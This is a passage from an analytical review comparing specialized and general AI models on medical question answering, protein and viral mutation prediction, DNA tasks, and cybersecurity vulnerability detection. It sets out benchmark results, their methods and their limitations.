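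Familiarity with the product seems to have helped OpenEvidence, but it does not explain the whole lead. The accuracy figure was +33.8 among physicians with OpenEvidence accounts and +22.6 among those without. Answer length also mattered. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons, and in the few where it wrote the longer one, it roughly broke even on accuracy. Its last place may therefore be mostly due to its short answers. OpenEvidence also did better with longer answers, but it still led when its answer was the shorter one.

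Feng and colleagues also had the three general models judge the same pairs of answers. The models generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best but ranked the others quite differently. GPT-5.5 favored its own answers so strongly that its rankings correlated slightly negatively with the physicians'. Combining the three models' judgments did not improve agreement much, which casts doubt on the panel that graded HealthBench in the *Nature Medicine* study.

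Each study took its real-world questions from users of one side's product, and that side won, which probably explains part of the difference in results. Many of the published OpenEvidence questions are short lookups, such as what size separates a lung nodule from a lung mass. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programs at a Boston research center, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups and takes tricky cases to a general model. If other doctors do the same, both studies' results could be correct for the questions they used.

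But the source of the questions cannot explain why the two HealthBench results differ. In the *Nature Medicine* study, OpenEvidence trailed every frontier model on HealthBench by more than 14 points. When Feng's physicians compared answers to 187 HealthBench questions, it had a positive win difference of 14.1 on accuracy. Physicians had replaced the model graders, and OpenEvidence had had nine more months to improve. The preprint cannot show which change mattered more.

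### Breast cancer, psychiatry and newer tools

General models had their clearest win in a German study. *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care* (Freudenberg, Knitza and colleagues, 2026) compared treatment plans that ChatGPT-5 Thinking, OpenEvidence and Prof. Valmed wrote for 20 fictitious patients. Prof. Valmed is a German product that the European Union has certified as a medical device. Seven breast cancer specialists from seven university hospitals rated the plans without knowing which system had written each one. On measures such as safety and adherence to guidelines, ChatGPT averaged between 4.2 and 4.4 out of 5, OpenEvidence between 2.5 and 2.9, and Prof. Valmed between 2.3 and 2.6. The specialists ranked ChatGPT first in 135 of 140 rankings.

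The format of the test probably explains some of that gap. ChatGPT wrote 927 words on average, compared with 322 for OpenEvidence and 419 for Prof. Valmed. The researchers removed citations to hide which system had written each plan, but citations are a main selling point of both specialized products. They also always showed the three answers in the same order. Still, the gap is much larger than in the other studies, and each of the seven specialists separately rated ChatGPT highest.

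Response time may explain the difference in results better than medical knowledge does. ChatGPT took 159 seconds per answer and OpenEvidence took 9. A product designed for quick answers between patients gives up some of the computation that helps with a complicated treatment plan. OpenEvidence has since introduced a default model that answers in under five seconds and another, Snow, that takes five minutes over complex cases, according to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*. Freudenberg and colleagues ran their test in August and September 2025, so it covers none of these models. They also mention a study in which the same three systems did about equally well at diagnosing rheumatology cases.

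MedGemma came close to much larger general models on *PsychiatryBench*, a set of psychiatric tasks, averaging 78.5% against 80.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 80.4% for DeepSeek-R1. It beat nearly all the general models at identifying specific disorders and scored 87.4% on multiple-choice questions, one of the highest results. It trailed the best general models on open-ended work, scoring 81.7% on treatment plans and 87.7% on linked series of questions, while they reached about 96%. Medical training seems to have helped most with recalling and classifying.

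OpenEvidence has made the strongest recent claim for a specialized model with Darwin. In the company's own tests, Darwin answered all 660 MedQA questions correctly and Claude Fable 5 missed about two, scoring 99.7%, so MedQA can no longer separate the leading systems. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI*, the company also reported that Darwin ranked first on three harder benchmarks, including MedXpertQA, where it scored 72.8%. Only approved institutions and researchers can use Darwin, so most outsiders cannot check these results.

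### Microsoft's diagnostic panel

Medical specialization can come from the software around a general model. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) introduced the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), a harness that has general models play a panel of doctors. The panel starts with a short description of a patient, then asks questions and orders tests one at a time. The simulated doctors propose and debate diagnoses, and the software tracks what each test would cost. When the panel is confident enough, it commits to a diagnosis.

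Microsoft tested MAI-DxO on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It first compared the system with 21 generalist doctors. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* reports that the doctors had to work without search engines, textbooks or help from colleagues, and solved about 20% of the cases.

The version that *Science* published in October 2026 included a fairer comparison, in which MAI-DxO solved 83% of the journal's cases and generalist doctors with reference materials solved 36%. On more typical emergency cases, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports scores of 80% for MAI-DxO and 47% for the doctors. Hospitals would normally send the harder cases to specialists, whom Microsoft did not test.

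In 2025 Microsoft's harness raised the accuracy of the general models inside it by an average of 11 percentage points, according to Maginative's *Microsoft's MAI-DxO Crushes Doctors at Medical Diagnosis while Cutting Costs*. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reports in *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) that, according to the *Science* study's data, much of the system's improvement came from better underlying models, with the harness adding to it. Microsoft tried models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek, and got its best results with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

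The medical part of MAI-DxO is its procedure, so Microsoft can replace the underlying general model when a better one comes out, whereas Google would have to repeat MedGemma's medical training on a new base model. Like OpenAI's Daybreak package in security, MAI-DxO depends on general models, though it may keep outperforming each new one used alone.

OpenEvidence could also be built this way. It does not disclose its base model or how it trains its systems, so even if it beat Claude or Gemini in a fair test, the result would not show whether the win came from a medical model or from a general model with good medical software.

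### Evidence from patients

These studies measured exam answers, physicians' opinions of written advice, and diagnoses in simulated cases, but none measured whether patients did better. Models that score well on exams can still do poorly on tasks closer to clinical practice. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) tested ten models on Chinese-language material. The models scored at least 0.975 out of 1 on knowledge of medical guidelines, but between 0.182 and 0.447 on real laboratory scenarios. They were fairly good at picking out the relevant facts about a patient (0.770 on average) but poor at matching them to evidence (0.165) or making recommendations (0.160).

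Ghassemi told Spichak that there is not enough evidence to claim that any of these systems improves patient outcomes. Rodman thinks patient outcomes are the wrong standard for OpenEvidence and UpToDate, because he regards them as reference works that nobody expects to affect outcomes by themselves. His argument works for looking up a dose, but it is less convincing for a treatment plan or a diagnosis, where a doctor may act on the answer directly. Microsoft plans to study MAI-DxO in a hospital, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

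## Protein and genome models compared with general language models

Researchers can put the same question to clinical products and general models because both answer in ordinary language. Sequence models matter for the argument about pausing because they do not need a frontier language model, but they are harder to compare with general models. They take in a string of letters representing a protein or a stretch of DNA and return numbers.

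### How a sequence model scores a mutation

A protein is a chain of amino acids. Each of the 20 common amino acids has its own letter, so biologists can write a protein as a string of text. Meta built ESM-2, a family of protein models, by hiding some of the letters in millions of these strings and training the models to predict them from the rest.

The model learned which amino acids occur in which contexts. Evolution tends to eliminate proteins that work badly, so an amino acid that almost never appears in a given context would probably do harm there. The model can therefore rank mutations by likely harm without training on laboratory measurements of them. Researchers call this zero-shot prediction.

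*From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) sets out the usual scoring method for ESM-2 and similar models. The software hides the position where the mutation occurs, reads off the model's probabilities for the new amino acid and the original one, and subtracts their logarithms:

score = log *p*(new amino acid) − log *p*(original amino acid)

Suppose a protein has leucine at position 40. When that position is hidden, the model gives leucine a probability of 0.60, the similar amino acid isoleucine 0.15, and proline, which puts a kink in the chain, 0.001. Using natural logarithms, the change to isoleucine scores log(0.15/0.60), or about −1.4, and the change to proline scores about −6.4. The model predicts that the change to isoleucine would do little damage and the change to proline a lot.

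Other sequence models, such as ProGen2, predict each amino acid only from those before it, much as GPT models predict words. For these models, the software compares the likelihood of the whole mutated protein with that of the original.

Both methods assume that a likely sequence is a good one. *From Likelihood to Fitness* argues that this assumption often fails, because likelihood also reflects which proteins share an ancestor and which species biologists have sequenced. A protein from a heavily studied group of bacteria can look likely just because the training data contain hundreds of its relatives. The problem gets worse as models grow, since a larger model picks up more of these accidental patterns. Making a sequence model bigger is therefore a less reliable way to improve it than it has been for general language models.

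### Rank correlation

Laboratories can check these predictions with deep mutational scanning, in which they make thousands of variants of one protein and measure how well each works. The measurements, such as binding strength or cell growth, are not in the same units as the model's scores, so researchers compare only how the variants rank on each.

The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation. If *d* is the difference between a mutation's rank in the model's list and its rank in the laboratory's list, and there are *n* mutations and no ties, then

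ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Spearman's ρ is 1 when two rankings are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. If the laboratory ranks five mutations 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the model ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, four mutations are off by one place, so Σ*d*² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8.

Real scores are much lower. The standard test is ProteinGym, a public collection that includes 217 deep mutational scanning experiments on substitutions, where one amino acid replaces another. Eris (2026), an independent researcher, reports an average of 0.390 for Proust, a small protein model, which is within 0.01 of the score for the 650-million-parameter version of ESM-2. Most of the stronger methods give a protein model extra information, such as the protein's three-dimensional structure or the sequences of related proteins, according to *Compressing the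 collective knowledge of ESM into a single protein language model* (2026).

### General models ranking mutations

General language models can attempt the same task if the prompt includes the sequences. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes ProteinGym Hard, a test in which the model ranks a subset of a protein's mutants and Anthropic compares the ranking with published laboratory measurements. Opus 5 scored 47.7%, which is a rank correlation of 0.477. Claude Mythos 5 scored 45.8%, Opus 4.8 scored 40.0% and Sonnet 5 scored 36.6%.

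Claude's score of 0.477 cannot be compared directly with Proust's 0.390, because the two figures come from different selections of mutations and Anthropic gives no sequence model's score on its own selection. Determining whether a general model has overtaken protein models would require testing Claude and the strongest protein predictors on exactly the same mutants. The scores do show that general models have some ability here and that it is growing, since Opus 5 scored almost eight points higher than Opus 4.8.

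It is less clear how a general model does this. Claude could run code and edit files during the test but had no package managers, which presumably kept it from installing a protein model. Claude could still have used textbook knowledge, such as proline's tendency to disrupt a protein chain, or written a short program to apply such rules.

Opus 5 may also have memorized some of the answers. ProteinGym's measurements are public, and the model's training data extend to May 2026, so they may include some of these measurements or papers discussing them. Memorization is less likely for ESM-2 because it learned from natural protein sequences, without the laboratory scores.

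Designing a sequence is harder than ranking a list of candidates. *Generalists vs. Specialists*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, tested language models on artificial design problems that imitate the constraints on real biological molecules. The models struggled when researchers only prompted them, but became competitive with a specialized solver, and sometimes better, when an optimization algorithm used them to propose sequences repeatedly. As with Medprompt and MAI-DxO, much of the general model's performance came from the procedure around it.

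### Predicting changes in viruses

Predicting mutations in viral proteins is a defensive task. The World Health Organization recommends influenza vaccine strains twice a year, and manufacturers then have about six months to produce the vaccine. If the virus changes in the meantime, the vaccine matches it poorly. The vaccine's measured effectiveness in the United States ranged from 19% to 60% between 2009 and 2025. A model that predicted which mutations would spread could give manufacturers a head start.

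*ViroGym* (Zhou, Golob and colleagues, 2026) tested how close protein models are to doing this. Several of the researchers work at GSK, a drug company that sells vaccines and would benefit from better predictions, though none of the models tested were GSK's. The benchmark has three parts. The first uses 79 deep mutational scanning experiments on proteins from 13 types of virus. The second uses 21 sets of measurements of how well people's antibodies block different influenza strains. For the third, the models ranked 24,187 mutations in the spike protein of the COVID-19 virus, and the researchers compared the rankings with how common each mutation became between 2020 and 2025.

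The table gives average rank correlations. BLOSUM62, in the last row, is a 1992 matrix that scores each possible swap of amino acids by how often it occurs among related proteins. It uses no machine learning and ignores where in the protein the swap occurs.

| Model | Laboratory mutation scans | Influenza antibodies | Mutations in circulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProGen2 | 0.293 | 0.225 | 0.402 |
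| Tranception | 0.274 | 0.232 | 0.401 |
| ESM-1v | 0.195 | 0.228 | 0.268 |
| ESM-2 | 0.173 | 0.227 | 0.258 |
| BLOSUM62 | 0.213 | 0.224 | 0.384 |

BLOSUM62, the old substitution table, beat both ESM models on the laboratory scans and on the circulating mutations. On influenza antibodies, no model was reliably better than the others, and BLOSUM62 did about as well as any of them. ProGen2's advantage is clearer in predicting which mutations became most common. Its largest version placed 43% of the most common tenth of mutations in its own top tenth, compared with 31% for BLOSUM62 and 10% for guessing.

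The results are probably weak partly because the developers of most protein models leave viral proteins out of the training data. Zhou and colleagues also suggest that ProGen2 benefited from a larger and more varied collection of sequences. Size alone did not help ESM-2. Its versions range from 8 million to 15 billion parameters, and the one that did best on circulating mutations had 35 million.

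The scores probably understate what newer protein models can do, because the researchers used only models trained on data from before 2021 to keep the answers out of the training data. They note that ESM3, a later model, did better than a mid-sized ESM-2 on the laboratory scans. They also report the absolute value of each correlation, which gives a model credit even for a list in reverse order, though using signed values hardly changed the models' ranking.

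Even so, the models identified mutations that laboratory experiments missed. Zhou and colleagues examined mutations from five periods of the pandemic in the part of the spike protein that attaches to human cells. ProGen2 identified between 30% and 75% of the mutations that later became common. Laboratory scans of binding identified 30% in 2021 and none by 2025, perhaps because a scan measures one property under fixed conditions while a circulating virus faces many pressures. The two methods mostly picked different mutations, so a vaccine team would have reason to use both.

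The pandemic result covers one protein of one virus. Zhou and colleagues mention another benchmark, EVEREST, on which current models could not make reliable predictions for more than half of the viruses that the World Health Organization considers pandemic threats. They recommend using the scores to choose candidates for laboratory work, not to replace it. They tested no general language models, so how one would compare with the protein models on these tasks is unknown. A lookup table from 1992 is competitive on two of the three tasks, so a general model would not need to do especially well to compete.

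### Language models tuned for biology

*LiveProteinBench* (Rong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared general models with a different kind of specialized model, language models with extra training on biology. These models, BioMedGPT-R1, EvoLlama and Evolla, have between 8 and 17 billion parameters and answer questions in words.

The researchers, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, wrote about 1,800 multiple-choice questions on 12 topics, such as which reaction a protein speeds up or where in the cell it works. To limit contamination, they used only proteins added to the public database UniProt after January 1, 2025, and only answers that experiments had confirmed. The table shows the percentage of correct answers overall and on three of the topics.

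| Model | All questions | Reaction the protein speeds up | Biological process | Enzyme classification number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60.7 | 79.5 | 68.9 | 24.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.0 | 55.0 | 57.5 | 27.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6 | 66.5 | 42.5 | 23.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.2 | 35.0 | 41.5 | 31.0 |
| BioMedGPT-R1 | 31.8 | 35.0 | 45.6 | 22.5 |
| EvoLlama | 24.3 | 25.5 | 25.9 | 27.5 |
| Evolla | 23.0 | 24.0 | 28.0 | 17.0 |

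The best general model was almost 29 points ahead of the best specialized one. The biology models' one good result was on biological processes, where BioMedGPT-R1 beat Claude and Qwen. EvoLlama and Evolla scored about what guessing would give if each question had four options. No model did well on enzyme classification numbers, the formal codes for reactions, and GPT-5 scored only 17% on the temperatures to which proteins are adapted.

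Rong and colleagues found that the specialized models more often gave invalid or badly formatted answers, so part of the gap has little to do with biology. The same weakness accounted for many of the losses by medical models in the study by Jeong and colleagues. GPT-5 is also presumably far larger than any of the three specialized models, but size doesn't explain the whole gap, because general models of roughly the same size as the specialized ones often outperformed them too.

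The date restriction seems to have worked. When the researchers tested several models on proteins published in 2020, the models scored noticeably higher, as expected if they had memorized some of the older material. But a new database entry can still closely resemble an old protein, so the test is stronger evidence that a model can handle new examples than that it can handle new kinds of protein.

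These results reveal little about ESM-2 or ProGen2, because neither can answer a multiple-choice question in English and *LiveProteinBench* does not cover the effects of mutations, which researchers mostly use such models to predict. A general model may well be best for explaining what a new protein does even if a sequence model is still better for ranking 5,000 variants of it. Someone who reads only that general models beat "specialized biological models" by more than 20 points could easily miss this difference.

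### General and specialized DNA models

In DNA research, even the general models are sequence models. *Benchmarking DNA foundation models for genomic and genetic tasks* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared five of them with three narrower models, AlphaGenome, Enformer and Sei, which learned to predict laboratory measurements along the genome, such as which regions are active in a given type of cell. The researchers, most of whom work at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, tested models built by other people.

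One task was to separate DNA variants that probably change how strongly a gene is expressed from variants that do not. The measure was AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5. AlphaGenome reached 0.80, Enformer 0.77 and the best general DNA model, Caduceus-Ph, 0.65. AlphaGenome also led on three other types of variant that affect how cells process a gene's output.

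The order changed on the task of telling disease-causing variants from common ones. The general model NT-v2 scored 0.73 and Enformer 0.69, though AlphaGenome was not in that comparison. So a narrow model has an advantage when it was trained on measurements close to what the user wants to know, but the advantage can disappear on a related question.

Like NTI, Feng, Wu and colleagues also conclude that specialized models are better at predicting gene expression in individual people, but their detailed results give this little support. All the models did badly. Among those that process long stretches of DNA, HyenaDNA, a general model, had an average correlation of 0.137, compared with 0.129 for Enformer, a specialized one. *The DNA dialect*, a review of the field, finds that no single DNA model is best for every purpose.

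The general DNA models might do better than they did in this test if a laboratory fine-tuned them for its own task. The researchers fed the models' internal representations to a simple classifier without fine-tuning, because fine-tuning would have made it harder to compare the models fairly.

### General models that use sequence models

A biologist can use both kinds together, with the general model running a sequence model as a tool. The general model reads the biologist's request, finds the right protein sequence, uses ESM to score the mutations and explains the results. Scripps AI Enablement's *Score point mutations for functional impact with a protein language model* is a practical guide to the scoring step and points readers to a ready-made ESM add-on for Claude.

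The general model can also check the sequence model's rankings. According to *Rank-and-Reason* (2026), protein models often fail to account for basic physical constraints, so experts have had to search the rankings by hand for usable candidates. The paper proposes using a group of language-model agents instead.

In *Interleaved Tool-Call Reasoning for Protein Function Understanding*, Fan, Ma and colleagues give a reason to prefer tools to reasoning alone. When they trained a language model to reason about proteins in text, it mostly learned to repeat superficial keywords and gained no new biological knowledge. In *LiveProteinBench*, however, step-by-step reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's score by more than five points. The results probably differ because reasoning helps a model use information it already has, while a question about an unfamiliar protein may require information the model lacks.

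In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude, a general model, had designed working binders for 14 of 15 targets, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026). Binders are proteins designed to attach to a chosen target, and they are useful in drugs and diagnostic tests. Anthropic was reporting on its own models, but two outside laboratories tested the binders, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*.

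Adaptyv Bio, a company that runs automated protein tests, presents the experiment as an example of three layers working together, in which general models plan the project, specialized models predict structures and design proteins, and laboratories measure the results. Adaptyv sells the laboratory testing, so it has an interest in this account. But if Claude did work this way, specialized design models deserve a good part of the credit. The experiment does not show a general model replacing protein models. In a separate protein design test in which Claude had no tools, Anthropic scored Opus 5 at 42.5% and Opus 4.8 at 32.0%, based on computed properties and not on laboratory results.

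### Joint models

Developers can also combine the two kinds of model into one. The Arc Institute's *BioReason-Pro* connects the protein model ESM3 to Qwen3, a general open-weight language model. It predicts what a protein does and writes out its reasoning, so that a biologist can decide whether the prediction is worth testing in an experiment.

A sequence model represents each letter as a long list of numbers, and a language model represents each word in a similar way, but the two sets of numbers are unrelated, so connecting the models requires a conversion. *Building Foundation Models That Reason* (Wang, 2026) describes how BioReason, an earlier system for DNA, does this. BioReason leaves the DNA model unchanged and multiplies its output by a learned matrix to convert it into the form the language model expects. The language model can then process a stretch of DNA alongside the words of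 a question.

BioReason-Pro also receives predictions from GO-GPT, a smaller model that assigns proteins terms from a standard vocabulary of functions. BioReason-Pro's developers trained it on more than 130,000 examples of reasoning written by GPT-5, then used reinforcement learning to reward answers that matched experimental findings. Wang, one of the developers, reports that it achieved an Fmax of 73.6% when predicting function terms, higher than ESM-2's. Fmax is a model's best F1 score across all cutoffs for how confident it must be before a prediction counts.

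A language model also gave BioReason-Pro's written summaries 8.0 out of 10, but this is weaker evidence because such graders often disagreed with physicians. Feeding representations of protein sequence and structure into a language model does not guarantee a good result, since EvoLlama also does this and scored near the bottom on *LiveProteinBench*. Comparing BioReason-Pro with the latest general models on the same new proteins would be more informative than comparing it with ESM-2 again.

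### What a halt on either part would leave

Sequence models could keep improving even if work on more capable general models stopped. Eris trained Proust in about 40 GPU-hours, and it nearly matched ESM-2 with 1/62 of the training computation. *Compressing the collective knowledge of ESM into a single protein language model* describes how to use existing ESM models to train one another to predict mutations more accurately, without a general language model.

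Combined systems would lose more but would still work. Existing Claude models could call new protein models as they came out, and Qwen3's parameters would remain available for a successor to BioReason-Pro. BioReason-Pro's developers relied on GPT-5 for training examples, so they would need continued access to that model or to examples it had already generated. Progress would stall on the general model's share of the work, such as planning a long project or noticing that a result makes no sense.

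A halt on new sequence models would have nearly the opposite effect. General models would get better at running ESM3 and interpreting its output, but its predictions would stay the same. Claude's rising scores on ProteinGym Hard suggest that general models could partly compensate on their own, but nobody has shown this for viruses. Vaccine developers would probably lose the most, because the protein models in *ViroGym* were often no better than a lookup table from 1992 and still need to improve a lot.

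## Small language models trained for cybersecurity

Like hospitals, security teams have reasons to want a small, cheap model they can run on their own hardware. Their logs, source code and incident reports are confidential, and Schmidt, Kaiser and Spiekermann's *Language Models in Cybersecurity* found that all seven security tasks it examined can involve personal data. Cisco, IBM and several university groups have trained small security models, and all of them report matching or beating much larger general models.

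Most of these wins are on tasks where the model recalls a fact or classifies preselected text or code. Searching a whole program for flaws also requires the model to decide where to look and how to confirm what it finds.

### Linking vulnerabilities to weaknesses

A newly disclosed software flaw usually gets a CVE record, an entry in a public catalog of individual vulnerabilities. A second catalog, CWE, lists general types of weakness, such as writing past the end of a memory buffer. CTIBench, a public benchmark of threat-intelligence skills, includes a test of root-cause mapping, which means reading a CVE description and naming the CWE type behind it. Another test has multiple-choice questions about attack methods, attackers and defenses.

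Small models get their best results on root-cause mapping. Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B, the security model built on Llama 3.1-8B, was an early example in April 2025. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (Levi, Ohayon and colleagues, 2025) then introduced IBM's CyberPal 2.0, a family of four models with 4 to 20 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Released | Root-cause mapping | Multiple choice | Who reported the score |
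|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | July 2024 | 63.0 | 62.3 | Cisco |
| Foundation-Sec-8B | April 2025 | 72.0 | 66.2 | Cisco |
| Llama 3.1-70B | July 2024 | 70.9 | 67.8 | Cisco |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 65.9 | 67.0 | Cisco |
| Sec-Gemini v1 | April 2025 | 86.1 | 86.3 | Google |
| gpt-oss-120B | August 2025 | 80.0 | 69.4 | IBM |
| CyberPal 2.0, 4B | October 2025 | 81.2 | 69.7 | IBM |
| CyberPal 2.0, 20B | October 2025 | 87.4 | 75.7 | IBM |

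Security training raised the score of Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B on root-cause mapping by nine points, matching Llama 3.1-70B, a general model almost nine times its size. On two broader tests of security knowledge, training brought no improvement. The model's score stayed at 84.8% on CyberMetric and fell from 73.5% to 72.3% on SecBench. Llama 3.1-70B scored 7 points higher on CyberMetric and 11 points higher on SecBench. Foundation-Sec-8B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also fell after training, from 61.7% to 59.3%.

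The comparison with GPT-4o-mini was slightly uneven because Kassianik and colleagues included five worked examples only in their own model's prompt. That model needed the examples to pick up the answer format because it had no instruction tuning, but the examples may also account for some of its six-point lead.

IBM's results are stronger. Levi and colleagues started with about 400,000 security questions and answers that an earlier project had generated from public catalogs. For each of 105 question types, experts helped write a template of the reasoning steps a good answer should follow. OpenAI's general open-weight model gpt-oss-120B then searched the web for evidence and rewrote the short answers to fit the templates. IBM trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B on the resulting dataset.

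The 20-billion-parameter CyberPal came first on root-cause mapping, ahead of GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini and Sec-Gemini v1, but its lead over Sec-Gemini was only 1.3 points, which could be chance. One of the paper's tables gives the 20B model 84.7%, which would put it behind Sec-Gemini. This looks like a misprint, since the model's published average is consistent only with a score of 87.4%. IBM also ranks the smallest CyberPal second against the four outside models, behind only Sec-Gemini.

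The larger problem is the choice of comparison models. GPT-4o dates from May 2024, o1 from December 2024 and o3-mini from January 2025, and OpenAI had already released GPT-5 by October 2025. Sec-Gemini was newer than those three, but it is also a specialized product, a version of Gemini that Google connected to live threat intelligence. IBM copied Google's evaluation method to keep costs down. The researchers disclose that they all work at IBM.

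IBM's tables show that general models were improving quickly at this task. The general model gpt-oss-120B, released four months after Foundation-Sec-8B, scored eight points higher than Cisco had reported for its model. It came within about a point of the smallest CyberPal, which has roughly a thirtieth as many parameters, so security training still allowed a much smaller model to perform about as well.

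Some of CyberPal's skill probably came from gpt-oss-120B. When Llama 4 Maverick rewrote the training answers instead, the 4-billion-parameter model's average over nine benchmarks hardly changed, but its score on root-cause mapping fell from 81.2% to 70.8%. Levi and colleagues conclude that the method does not depend on a particular large model, which seems right for the average but not for root-cause mapping, the task behind the headline result.

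Both companies also trained on public security catalogs, and CTIBench draws its questions from the same kind of source. This overlap is legitimate because defenders need to know the catalogs, but they mostly need help with new vulnerabilities. IBM built one test from 2025 vulnerabilities to avoid contamination. Models had to revise a flaw's severity score for a particular product, and a perfect test result was 1. CyberPal's 8B model scored 0.834 and the general Qwen3-8B scored 0.825. The gain was larger at 14B, from 0.740 to 0.833, but IBM counted an answer with no severity score as the worst possible error, so some of that gain may come from better formatting.

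CyberPal did worse when it had to read long documents. On a test of reasoning about full threat reports, GPT-4o got 53.6% of the questions exactly right and CyberPal's 14B model got 45.1%, even though CyberPal had easily beaten GPT-4o on root-cause mapping. CyberPal's 8B model got fewer questions exactly right than the general Qwen3-8B but scored higher on a measure that gives partial credit. IBM skipped the benchmark's malware section because the prompts can run to 128,000 tokens and IBM had trained CyberPal on at most 8,000 at a time.

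At all four sizes, CyberPal also used insecure patterns in its code more often than the general model it was compared with, by 3 to 9 points on average. Levi and colleagues suggest that this is because the general models had gone through safety training, while CyberPal started from versions that had not.

### Judging single functions

Deciding whether a given function contains a flaw is closer to finding vulnerabilities, but it is still classification. In *VulnLLM-R*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model for this task. They had two larger open models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, reason about each training example eight times, and kept the shortest reasoning that reached the right answer. When every attempt failed, the researchers wrote hints about that type of weakness, asked again, and then removed the hints from the training prompt. This gave them about 30% more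 usable examples.

VulnLLM-R had a higher F1 score than o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Python, C/C++ and Java. It also beat both of its teacher models, probably because the researchers had filtered out those models' mistakes. Nie and colleagues point out that they trained the model on no Java. But the Java test and some of the C/C++ training data both came from Juliet, a collection of artificial test programs, so the Java examples may have been more familiar to the model than the lack of Java training suggests.

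o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were both more than seven months old when the paper appeared in December 2025. In May 2026, Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026), in *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, ran six newer frontier models on 150 functions from the same test set. They work for the company behind two specialized models, SuperIntel Defense-LLM and SuperIntel Attack-LLM, and they argue that security needs foundation models of its own. Both SuperIntel models started from an open model with 80 billion parameters, so they are not small by the standards of the others in this section.

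| Model | Flaws caught (of 78) | Harmless functions flagged (of 72) | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperIntel Defense-LLM | 66 | 7 | 9.7% |
| Codex 5.3 | 64 | 11 | 15.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70 | 20 | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58 | 24 | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71 | 26 | 36.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72 | 31 | 43.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70 | 33 | 45.8% |

The paper summarizes the frontier models' false positive rates as 10% to 50%. The specialized model had the lowest rate, but it raised four fewer false alarms than OpenAI's Codex 5.3 and caught two more flaws, a difference that could easily be luck. Four of the six frontier models caught more flaws than the specialized model. SuperIntel had trained its model to answer "benign" when unsure, so much of the difference may be in how readily each model raises an alarm. Dahiya and colleagues gave every model the same prompt and did not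 ask the frontier models to be more cautious about raising alarms. They also ran GPT-5.4 with its reasoning switched off. They left out both the 80-billion-parameter base model and VulnLLM-R, so the results cannot show what the security training added.

In a codebase where few functions are flawed, false alarms would far outnumber real flaws even at a false positive rate of 9.7%. The Defense model is much faster, though, taking 2.3 seconds per function against 21.9 for Codex 5.3.

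Language models can also reach a correct verdict for the wrong reasons. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond True or False*, tested ten models and found that this was true of 30.3% of their correct verdicts. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rightly called a function vulnerable but blamed the wrong line and praised the faulty one as good practice, so a developer who followed its advice would have left the flaw in place.

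Lu and colleagues trained their own 8-billion-parameter model to list, for each step of its reasoning, the earlier steps it relied on. When the prompt named the type of weakness to look for, the model scored 78.9%, against 76.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was only a few months old at the time, which makes this one of the fairer comparisons by date. But the test had only 228 code samples, so the result is best treated as a tie. Also, a defender searching for unknown flaws does not know which type to name in the prompt.

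*Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) includes the newest general models in any of these tests. It compares VulnLens, a trained detector, with GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 526 functions. VulnLens avoided some false alarms that all three general models raised, but missed some flaws in input checking that they caught, so a team could benefit from running VulnLens alongside a general model. All four models failed when the evidence lay outside the function they were given.

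That last failure limits what any single-function test can show. The test's designer has already found the right function and often some of the code around it, and finding that code is a large part of a security researcher's work. The security company AISLE's tests of small general models have the same limitation.

### Searching whole programs

Nie and colleagues built a harness that runs VulnLLM-R on entire projects. The harness identifies the functions that outside input can reach, then gives the model each one in turn, along with code from three of the paths that lead to it. The model can retrieve other functions by name. This turns the search into thousands of separate classifications, which suits a model that needs little compute. VulnLLM-R finished searching each of five projects within an hour on a single GPU.

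The researchers ran o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the same harness, and VulnLLM-R raised the fewest false alarms of the three. In FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program with two known flaws, Claude flagged 1,834 of 3,347 functions, too many for a security team to review. But VulnLLM-R found fewer of the flaws in Nginx, a widely used web server, especially those whose cause and effect were far apart in the code.

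The frontier models' better results on Nginx may overstate their ability to find flaws. Nie and colleagues suspect that the models drew on knowledge of Nginx from their training data, since their answers referred to details that the harness had not supplied. The scoring also counted a flaw as found if the model flagged any function that the official patch changed, so a model that flags half the functions in a project will find many flaws by luck.

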